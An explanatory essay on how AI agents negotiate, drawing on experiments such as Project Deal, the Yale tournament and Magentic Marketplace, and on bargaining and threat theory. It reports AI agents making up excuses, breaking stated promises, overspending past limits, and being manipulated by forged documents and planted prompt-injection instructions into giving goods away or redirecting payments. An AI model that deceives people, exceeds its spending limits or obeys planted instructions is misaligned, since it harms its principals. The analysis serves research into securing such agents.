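Some Project Deal participants asked for a friendly agent, while others wanted one that would make very low first offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from these sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

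The agents did respond to instructions. When one employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it did so throughout. But 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of toughness. Allowing for asking prices also complicates the result, because it removes one of a tough seller's main tactics, naming a high price, from the comparison.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to pitch, haggle and trade. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

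The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents knew their preferences. An agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61 per cent of pairs of books, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about what people wanted, rather than because they traded badly.

Project Swap also had a shared aim, for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. An agent that gives up its principal's favourite book so that another reader isn't left with nothing serves that aim but leaves its principal worse off. If scores were based only on what each principal gained, an agent that did this would score as a weak bargainer, although the employees might well have approved.

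A much larger experiment found that an agent's manner does matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write and refine prompts for negotiating agents, then ran over 180,000 negotiations between the agents in several scenarios. Warm agents consistently had better outcomes. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end up with no deal. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that entrants came from more than 40 countries and that many had assumed a ruthless agent would do best.

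The two styles can be compared by multiplying an agent's share of the surplus by the proportion of possible deals it closes. If a warm agent gets 45 per cent of the surplus and closes 95 per cent of deals, it averages about 43 per cent of the available surplus. If an aggressive agent gets 60 per cent and closes 65 per cent of deals, it averages 39 per cent, but it would average 45 per cent if it closed 75 per cent of them. The better style therefore depends on how often the other side walks away.

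The competition contradicts Anthropic's results less than it may seem to. With 180,000 negotiations, researchers can detect effects too small to show up in a few hundred deals. The entrants also worked on whole prompts, whereas most of Anthropic's employees gave a few words of advice in an interview. The link with warmth is only an association, since people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, such as by telling the agent to ask what the other side wanted.

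### What decided 15,000 negotiations

On December 5, 2026, Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement, covered in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), didn't name the models or the winner. Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, had published a tournament of the same size in April, in which o3 did best in both roles.

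Each of the five models bargained in both roles against every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 product listings. For a third of the listings, no price could benefit both sides. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they had up to ten rounds. The agents could send any messages they liked, but only a separate, formal command counted as an offer. The table shows the results for the 400 listings where a deal could benefit both sides.

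| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share as seller | Buyer's share × deal rate | Seller's share × deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better than buyers in nearly every pairing, probably because they named the first price. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly, but when o3 bargained with itself, the seller got 68 per cent of it. A researcher who saw only that price might conclude that the buyer was weak, although both sides were the same model.

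The clearest difference between o3 and the other models was its opening price. As a seller, it first asked for about 3.04 times its cost, while the others asked for 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. Bergemann and colleagues found that it then came down quickly, giving up an average of 55% of the remaining distance to its cost per round, the highest share of the five models.

With a cost of $100, these averages imply that o3 would open at $304, then ask for about $192, then $141. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest seller to concede, with a concession rate of 0.43. If it opened at $205, its next two prices would be about $160 and $134. Because it started so high, o3 could look generous by cutting its price by more than half and still be asking for more than Gemini.

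As a buyer, o3 did the opposite and conceded least, at 0.47 per round. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded most, at 0.67, and ended its talks soonest. It got the smallest share of any buyer and also closed the fewest deals (86 per cent, compared with 98 for o3), which is surprising because larger concessions should make agreement easier. Bergemann and his co-authors associate the low rate of deals with a cautious style, in which the model walks away more often. The same model did reasonably well as a seller, so the weakness was specific to buying.

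Stronger models were also more consistent. As a buyer, o3 got between 44 and 50 per cent of the surplus whether its limit was low or high. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17 per cent in the cheapest fifth of cases and 30 per cent in the most expensive, where the gap between the two sides' limits was usually wider.

These results fit the idea that high openings and well-paced concessions decided the outcome, but don't prove it. With only five models, many other differences could explain the ranking. The prompts also advised every agent to open aggressively and taper its concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed that advice. A direct test would vary one model's opening price and keep everything else the same.

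The success of o3 doesn't necessarily contradict the MIT finding that aggressive agents often fail to reach a deal, because the MIT competition's results concern an agent's manner and the tournament measured its offers. An agent can ask for three times its cost in a friendly tone, or be rude about a reasonable price. One that opens high, stays pleasant and makes visible concessions could do well in both.

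### When both sides know each other's limits

In the experiments above, each agent's limit stayed private unless the agent chose to reveal it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agents know more. Their ten models include some of the most recent in any bargaining experiment, such as GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Two copies of a model bargained over the price of one item, each told to maximise its own gains. Depending on the condition, the copies knew only their own limits, also knew whether a mutually beneficial price existed, or knew both limits exactly.

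The researchers allowed two, four or six messages, and the last could only accept or reject. With two messages and both limits known, this is an ultimatum game. They measured balance with a score of 4 × the buyer's share × the seller's share, which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when one side takes nearly everything. The table shows the average score among completed deals when both limits were known, and the split that would give that score if every deal were the same.

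| Model | Two messages | Equivalent split | Six messages | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 | 99.5 to 0.5 | 0.83 | 71 to 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.06 | 98 to 2 | 0.83 | 71 to 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.24 | 94 to 6 | 0.92 | 64 to 36 |

With a single offer, these models came close to the textbook solution. The proposer demanded almost everything, and in the deals they made, the responder accepted what was left. GPT-5.1 behaved the same way. Its sellers got 97 per cent of the surplus when they made the only offer and 0.4 per cent when the buyer made it. Yet GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent on average in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum experiment, where the prompt told it to respond as a human would. The bargaining prompt's instruction to maximise its own gains probably accounts for much of the difference.

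The even splits in longer talks are harder to explain by self-interest. In six-message talks, the agent that starts also sends the fifth message, which is the last chance to make an offer. If there is no penalty for delay, that agent can refuse everything until then and demand nearly the whole surplus, so a purely self-interested pair should reach the same lopsided deal however long they talk. Grok 4.7's sellers came close to this when they started, getting 98.7 per cent of the surplus in six-message talks. GPT-5.1's sellers got 74.5 per cent when they started and 32.6 per cent when they didn't. Most of the models either didn't reason that far ahead or followed some habit of compromise once they had room to trade offers.

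GPT-5.1 sometimes exploited the deadline. When the agents knew both limits, 57 per cent of its talks reached a final offer on the fifth message, compared with 17 per cent when they knew only that a deal was possible. In about three quarters of those final offers, the proposer demanded a larger share than it had before.

Knowing the other side's limit helped agents reach a deal, but the deal was often less even. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70 to 93 per cent when the agents went from knowing only that a deal was possible to knowing both limits. The balance score among its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, equivalent to moving from a 70–30 split to 94–6. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Counting a failed deal as zero, seven of the ten models did better overall with full information when they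 had six messages. When only the agent that moved second knew both limits, it could end up with less than its uninformed partner.

Full information did more harm in a market with several traders. Erdogan and colleagues had three buyers and three sellers each name a single, final price without discussion. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded only if the bid met or exceeded the asking price. Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and it costs the seller $50. If each knows the other's limit and tries to take most of the $40 surplus, the buyer may bid $55 and the seller may ask for $85, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

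When agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, Claude Opus 5.5's markets achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, this fell to 64 per cent. Grok 4.7's markets fell from 97 per cent to 62, and GPT-5.1's only from 99 to 91. With full information, sellers in every model's markets set their asking prices further above their costs. The rules still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but their prices were too far apart. Markets that mixed different models also did worse with full information in all six combinations tested.

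More detail helped when good trades were hard to find. In another game, two agents exchanged goods that each valued differently. With two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum, as agents more often replaced a good proposal with one that was better for themselves but worse for the pair. With ten kinds, there were many more possible exchanges, and exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models. A mediator that knew both sides' values and aimed for the largest total gain came close to the maximum, so a marketplace might do better to give the details to a mediator than to the agents. These markets were small and artificial, and the researchers didn't measure how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same market.

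### Splitting the difference, and other human habits

The sale of the folding bicycle for $65 shows several familiar conventions. The seller's agent suggested $75. Rowan's agent pointed out that the tyres and latch needed work and proposed to "meet in the middle at $55". The seller's agent offered to "split the difference and call it $65", which moved each side by $10, and Rowan's agent accepted at once.

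Sixty-five dollars is exactly halfway between $75 and $55. Rowan's agent had presented $55 as the middle, although it hadn't named an earlier price. It did this as people often do, to make a low offer sound reasonable. It had also announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend, which most human buyers would keep to themselves.

Splitting the difference divides the gap between two offers, not the surplus. Every extra dollar on the asking price raises the midpoint by 50 cents. If the seller's agent had asked for $95 and Rowan's had still replied with $55, the same rule would have given $75. Agents that follow this convention therefore reward whoever opens furthest from a reasonable price, and the result is fair only if both sides open about equally far from their limits.

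Models don't generally seem to match each other's concessions. In the Yale tournament, the average buyer's concession rate ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 depending on the model, so a firm agent often faced one that gave way faster. When people negotiate on eBay, sellers' prices also fall and buyers' offers rise, according to Backus and colleagues' 2020 analysis of more than 25 million negotiations, cited by Bergemann and his co-authors. The analysis also found that patient buyers paid less and experienced traders got more of the surplus. Patience was associated with better results for some of the models too. Galinsky and Mussweiler found in 2001 that first offers pull the final price towards them when people negotiate, which fits o3's success as a seller.

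Agents also appeal to fairness when it suits them. In one of Erdogan's trading games, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 27 to 93 per cent. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even exchange. Both agents evidently thought an offer should be balanced, even though they had been instructed only to maximise their own gains. This standard had some effect because the other agent could check the numbers. A shopper's agent that doesn't know the seller's costs couldn't make the same objection.

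Some of these habits probably come from human writing. When one Project Deal participant offered a free day with her dog, another employee's agent apologised for a slow reply and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person on the internet. If so, it could easily copy such people's haggling phrases too.

AI agents can bargain as successfully as people without bargaining in the same way. *PieArena* (2026) compares 167 negotiation sessions between people at an elite business school with more than 25,000 between language models. The best models performed as well as the business students but behaved differently. In 2022, Green and Plunkett trained agents on records of eBay negotiations. Those agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

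## How can AI negotiators be exploited?

An agent is exploitable if an opponent can reliably get more from it than from a competent negotiator in the same position. This happens when the agent concedes more than it needs to, follows habits the opponent can learn, believes false claims, or obeys instructions the opponent has planted in the conversation. Refusing unfair offers, as people do, protects against only some of these losses.

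### Giving away too much

Many models offer more than they need to in ultimatum games, and some are just as generous when they have real goods to sell.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a version of Claude ran for the company's staff. At first, the agent gave discounts indiscriminately and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

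In a second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to newer Claude models and appointed another AI agent as its manager. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It also issued three times as many refunds as before and twice as many store credits. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. It helped more to make simpler changes, which let the shopkeeper see what it had paid for each item and required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

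Buying agents can also concede too much. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over vehicles, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent below wholesale to 20 per cent above retail. Buyers with more to spend got smaller discounts, and the gap between the highest and lowest budgets was nearly 9 percentage points. Part of this gap probably arises because a buyer who can spend only the wholesale price must get a large discount or go without.

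But some buyers with the largest budget paid more than the retail price. Often, the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer revealed its budget despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid like this.

Some AI sellers also reveal the lowest price they would accept. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini did this early in the talks. Any price between $225,000 and $235,000 was acceptable to both sides, and human negotiators settled at around $230,000.

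### Predictable habits

Suppose a buyer's agent always offers $300 for a used laptop and then proposes to split the difference. The buyer would pay up to $500, and the seller would accept $300. The table shows what happens as the seller's opening price rises.

| Seller's opening price | Midpoint with $300 | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $400 | $100 | $100 |
| $600 | $450 | $50 | $150 |
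| $700 | $500 | $0 | $200 |
| $900 | $600 | −$100 | $300 |

If the agent's first offer is o and the most it will pay is L, the seller's best opening price is 2L − o, which here is $700. If nothing enforces the limit, the seller can open at $900 and leave the buyer $100 worse off than with no deal. The agent could defend itself by adjusting its own offer. For example, if it answered $700 with $100, the midpoint would return to $400.

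Language models can respond to high openings more strongly than this. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o played both sides of an apartment negotiation. The two sides settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,400 when the seller opened at $2,850. The extra $300 raised the final price by $250, whereas splitting the difference with an unchanged counteroffer would have raised it by $150.

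High opening prices from the seller raised the final price, yet the buyer's agent reported being more satisfied after them in 32 of 50 selected cases. An agent's own opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether it got a good deal. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was less swayed by high openings and paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

Knowing what the other side wants does not seem to solve the problem. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents about their partner's preferences. The agents considered these early in their reasoning, but the final agreements still depended heavily on the opening offers.

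*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also found that opening offers correlated with final terms in simulated supply contract negotiations using models including Gemini 3 Pro. The correlation was stronger when the buyer made the first offer. But a buyer's first offer partly reflects how much the goods are worth to it, so the offer would predict the final terms even without anchoring.

An agent that accepts the first offer it receives is even easier to exploit. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, messaged them and paid. Every model favoured the business whose proposal arrived first, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some settings. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although GPT-4.1 chose the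 first proposal only 4.5 times as often as the third in the contractor market. The stronger models did not favour the business at the top of the search results, so they probably stopped at the first acceptable offer.

An agent that habitually takes the first offer leaves the customer worse off when a later offer would have been better, though not when the offers are equally good. The habit also rewards businesses for replying fast instead of charging less. It may explain why longer lists of search results made customers worse off. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted less suitable businesses and then accepted their proposals too early.

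Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents worked on a shared software project, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A seller who finds a tactic that works on one copy may therefore be able to use it on thousands of others.

### Persuasion

An opponent can also give an agent a false reason to concede, by inventing hardship, claiming authority or flattering it. For example, the buyer agent that Liu and colleagues trained got a low price by understating its budget.

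In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal let Claude run a shop in its newsroom for three weeks. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, with instructions to make a profit. It kept to the rules while only a few people had access, before nearly 70 journalists joined.

One journalist, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another journalist cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

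Anthropic switched the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added an AI manager. For a while, the new version refused to lower prices. Long then forged a company document and the minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told the manager, which eventually accepted the claim, and everything was free again.

The same model, Sonnet 4.5, did much better in Magentic Marketplace. Bansal's team added false claims to some businesses' descriptions, including made-up awards, reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. The claims had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but they increased payments to the dishonest businesses when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models.

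The journalists could try one story after another for days, while a business description is a single message that can't be adjusted after the agent replies. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs thought the long record of messages might have made Claudius lose track of its goals. The newsroom model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers to customers. Even so, a test with one misleading message may greatly underestimate what a patient opponent can obtain.

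Newer models are better at noticing lies when they can compare sources. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports.

Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. But the experiment did not involve negotiation, and a shopper's agent that talks to only one seller has no second report to compare with the seller's. The experiment also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

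### Interference with the agent's instructions

A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An opponent can exploit this by writing a listing or message that looks like an instruction to the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike persuasion, which gives the agent a bad reason to accept a deal, a planted instruction can replace the agent's goal, so an agent that normally refuses high prices may stop comparing prices.

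Bansal and colleagues tested a mild and a forceful version of this attack. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and the two small open models to send every payment to the business that had written them. Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the forceful one in the restaurant market.

### Does a readiness to refuse protect an agent?

Refusing low offers helps a responder only if enough proposers expect it. Suppose a fraction e of proposers can tell a responder who refuses anything under $30 out of $100 from one who accepts any amount, and they offer the first $30 and the second $1. The remaining proposers can't tell them apart and offer everyone $20. The responder who refuses low offers earns 30e on average, while the one who accepts anything earns e + 20(1 − e), so refusing earns more only if e is above 20/49, or about 41 per cent.

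Even some of the newest models are unlikely to earn a reputation for refusing low offers, since GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a few per cent of the surplus in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment.

A sense of fairness can also make an agent easier to deceive, because the agent has to estimate the other side's gain. Suppose a buyer values a jacket at $100, the seller paid $60 for it, and the buyer's agent insists on at least half of the surplus. If the agent knows the cost, it will pay no more than $80. If the seller claims to have paid $90 and the agent believes it, the agent will pay up to $95 and regard the split as even.

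### Fixed price limits

A principal can instead set a fixed limit, such as $85 for the jacket. The agent then refuses to pay $95, whatever the seller claims about costs, without having to judge what is fair. The limit caps the price even if the seller doesn't know about it. If sellers expect the limit, it also deters them from asking for more, as a reputation for refusing unfair offers would.

An agent won't always keep to a price limit written into its instructions. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents to reject any deal above their budget and seller agents to reject any deal below cost. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent as a seller. The figures were 2.7 and 0.5 per cent for o3, and 0.4 and 1.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, which is when the limit mattered.

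A limit also has to cover the right actions. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the newsroom agent, Claudius, could make individual purchases of up to $80 on its own. The cap did not prevent the purchase of a PlayStation 5, which costs several times as much, or stop Claudius from giving stock away. A minimum selling price that Claudius could not change would have prevented the giveaways.

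Software outside the model can enforce limits more reliably. A payment protocol for AI agents, which Google developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses cryptographically signed "mandates". If a mandate stated a maximum price, the payment system could reject a more expensive purchase even if someone had deceived the agent or tampered with its instructions. The price limit would not stop the agent from buying something useless for less than the maximum.

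A price limit also does little to win the principal a good share of the surplus. In the laptop example, an agent with a $500 limit still pays $500 when the seller opens at $700, and its principal gains nothing. A limit of $420 guarantees the principal a gain of at least $80 from any deal, but it rules out deals with sellers who need more than $420. If another shop sells the same laptop for $420, the principal loses nothing by setting the limit there.

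If the seller learns the buyer's limit, that limit will become the price. A seller who knew about the $420 limit would open at $540 against the agent that splits the difference. A principal could keep the limit in the payment software and give the agent only a lower target price, so that the agent could not reveal the limit if a seller asked.

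## Will AI agents make threats, and how can a threatened agent respond?

Language models have made threats in simulated crises and when researchers told them to coerce, but most of their threats in the simulated crises failed. It is less clear whether AI agents would threaten one another in ordinary commerce. An agent that receives a threat can refuse, give in some of the time, or steer the threat towards something its principal doesn't care about.

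### Pay $40 or lose $100

A threat is a conditional plan to harm the other side in a way that also leaves the threatener worse off. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying isn't making a threat in this sense, because repossession benefits the bank.

Suppose a firm's agent demands $40 from a shop's agent and says the firm will otherwise run adverts attacking the shop. The adverts would cost the firm $10 and the shop $100.

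| What happens | Shop | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The shop pays | −$40 | +$40 |
| The shop refuses and the firm does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The shop refuses and the firm runs the adverts | −$100 | −$10 |

If the firm can still change its mind, its threat isn't credible. Once the shop has refused, running the adverts would cost the firm $10 and gain it nothing, so a firm that cares only about money would drop the plan. The shop can work this out in advance, so it refuses.

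The threat works if the firm commits itself, meaning that it binds its later choice in a way the shop can observe or infer. If the firm has already paid an agency to run the adverts unless the $40 arrives, the shop will lose either $40 or $100, so it pays. Even a partly believable threat can succeed, because paying costs the shop less than its expected loss whenever it thinks the chance of the adverts running is above 40 per cent.

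The shop can also commit to never paying. If the firm knows this, it won't make a binding threat, because it would lose $10 and gain nothing. If the firm can't tell which shops will refuse, and a fraction r of them do, a binding threat earns it an average of 40(1 − r) − 10r dollars. This is negative only when r is above 80 per cent, so a cheap threat can be worth making even if most targets refuse.

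The worst outcome occurs when both sides commit before either learns what the other has done. The firm has paid for the adverts, and the shop has locked its agent into refusing. The shop loses $100 and the firm loses $10, and both would have done better under any other outcome in the table.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion also encourages others to extort the agent, whereas striking an ordinary bargain doesn't encourage anyone to harm it.

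### Can software commit more credibly than people?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by limiting their own options, as long as the other side knows they have done so. One method he described was to send a representative who cannot change their instructions. An AI agent with fixed instructions and no way to contact its principal fits this description well.

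The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitments. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a briefcase worth $200, and the owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. A coldly rational owner would let the thief keep it. An owner known for losing their temper would go to court anyway, so the thief leaves the briefcase alone. The anger protects the owner only if others expect it and it is hard to fake.

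Software has no such visible anger, but it may be able to show its code. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that players could commit to programs that read each other's code before acting. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate too. A program could also show that it will never pay a threatener.

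*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this approach can fail if the other side can't inspect all the code, or if the owner can change it afterward. Both problems are serious for language models. Nobody can read a model's policy directly from its billions of parameters, and a developer can replace its instructions in seconds.

A model's promise is an unreliable commitment. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), researchers assigned public promises to leading models in six one-off games, and the models readily broke them when they gained by doing so. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of identical agents played games over ten rounds. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT agents broke their stated commitments 97 per cent of the time and Claude agents 27 per cent. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the GPT agents' rate fell from 97 per cent in the first round to 5 per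 cent in the last, so the rate depends on the game and the round as well as the model.

Payment software that enforces price limits can also keep an agent from paying a threatener. If a shop can prove that its system blocks all payments to unapproved recipients, a threatener has little reason to argue with the shop's agent. But automation can make threats more believable too. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control over whether the threats are carried out.

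### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent that always refuses unfair offers is hard to exploit, but it will get nothing from a partner who honestly disagrees about what is fair. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Under his proposal, an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would from a deal the agent considers fair. The other side then gains nothing by pretending to have a different idea of fairness.

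In the 2013 example, two agents would get 8 points each without cooperating, and one of them thinks 12 points each is fair. That agent should refuse a deal that gives it 11 points and the other agent 13, because accepting would reward the other agent for its demand. But it can accept 10 points for itself and 11 for the other, since both then get less than 12.

In a one-off ultimatum game, the whole sum is either shared out or lost, so there may be no such intermediate deal. In the 2016 reference page *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky solves this by having the responder randomly accept or reject unfair offers. Suppose a responder thinks that 50 out of 100 is fair and receives an offer of 30. The proposer would keep 70, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 50/70, or about 71 per cent. The proposer can then expect slightly less than the 50 they would get by offering half.

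The responder's expected payoff is about 0.71 × 30, or 21.4. Compared with certain acceptance, the rule lowers the responder's average payoff by 8.6 and the proposer's by 20. Outright refusal would lower them by 30 and 70. The next table applies the rule to other offers and compares it with the human acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Responder expects | Proposer expects | Human acceptance | Proposer expects from people |
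|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 96% | 48 |
| 40 | 83% | 33.3 | just under 50 | 79% | 47.4 |
| 30 | 71% | 21.4 | just under 50 | 45% | 31.5 |
| 20 | 62% | 12.5 | just under 50 | 27% | 21.6 |
| 10 | 56% | 5.6 | just under 50 | 20% | 18 |

People punish very low offers much more than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests this may make sense when some responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 30 with 70 per cent probability, which leaves the proposer with 49 on average. If more than one responder in fourteen instead accepts it 90 per cent of the time, offering 30 earns the proposer more than 50 on average. The stricter responders would then have to refuse more often to make up for the lenient ones.

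The rule has several weaknesses. Like any readiness to refuse, it helps only if proposers know about it. The responder also has to know how much the proposer gains. That is usually hidden in haggling, and it is hard to compare gains when one side cares mostly about price and the other about delivery dates. And if a proposer can take the same lopsided offer to someone else without losing anything, a refusal does the proposer no harm.

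A responder can also exploit the rule by falsely claiming that a larger share is fair. If the responder says 70 is fair, it accepts an offer of 50 with a probability just under 30/50, or 60 per cent. A proposer that cares only about money then expects slightly less than 30 from offering 50 and a certain 30 from offering 70, so it offers 70. Yudkowsky answers that proposers should resist too, by meeting excessive demands only some of the time, so that the responder expects less than 50. The false claim would therefore fail against a proposer with this kind of policy but succeed against one that cares only about money. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from first principles.

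Haggling creates another problem, because most AI agents can make a second offer. Suppose the proposer first offers 10, then 50 if the responder refuses. The responder accepts the 10 about 56 per cent of the time, so the proposer can expect about 72 on average and the responder about 28. In a discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin (2024) suggests refusing all early offers and applying the rule only to the final one. The responder would then have to know which offer was final, and to distinguish a proposer who was testing it from one who raised the offer after learning something new.

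### Giving in to threats at random

Samin extends the same idea to threats. The target refuses to give in just often enough that the threatener would have done better by cooperating. In one example, two drivers head towards each other, and a fair agreement is worth 2 to each. A driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, but each loses 100 if they crash. The other driver can swerve about 97 per cent of the time and still leave the stubborn driver with less than 2 on average.

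This protects the shop much less. If the shop pays with probability p, the threat earns the firm an average of 40p − 10(1 − p) dollars, which is negative only when p is below 20 per cent. With p just under 20 per cent, the shop loses about $88 on average if the firm makes its binding threat anyway, compared with $100 if it never pays. If the adverts cost the firm $360 instead of $10, the shop could pay almost 90 per cent of the time without making the threat profitable, and its average loss would fall to about $46. The more a threat costs to carry out, the more often a target can give in without making the threat profitable.

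Samin expects capable agents to recognise such policies and make few threats. One commenter objected that if a target can gain from a policy that ignores what the threatener does, the threatener can also gain from one that ignores what the target does. The firm might then commit to running its adverts however often shops refuse, hoping that some shops will change their policy, and theory alone doesn't determine who gives way.

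### Making the threat harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent but doesn't care about, in the hope that threateners will target it instead of the principal's real goals. This would reduce the harm from a threat without settling who should win. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named them in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

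The shop, for instance, could make its agent care as much about the firm burning $10 as about the firm spending $10 on adverts. The firm can then demand $40 and threaten to burn $10 of its own money. The agent pays just as often as it would to prevent the adverts, so the firm loses no bargaining power. But if the agent refuses and the firm burns the money, the shop loses nothing, whereas the adverts would have cost it $100.

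The firm has to believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. Even then, it has no reason to switch to the harmless threat, since both work equally well. The shop could encourage the switch by making its agent slightly less likely to pay when the firm threatens adverts. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a major obstacle, because each side may not know exactly how attractive the two threats are to the other.

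Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Before playing, they agree to use side payments and lotteries to replace each outcome with a better one.

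| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
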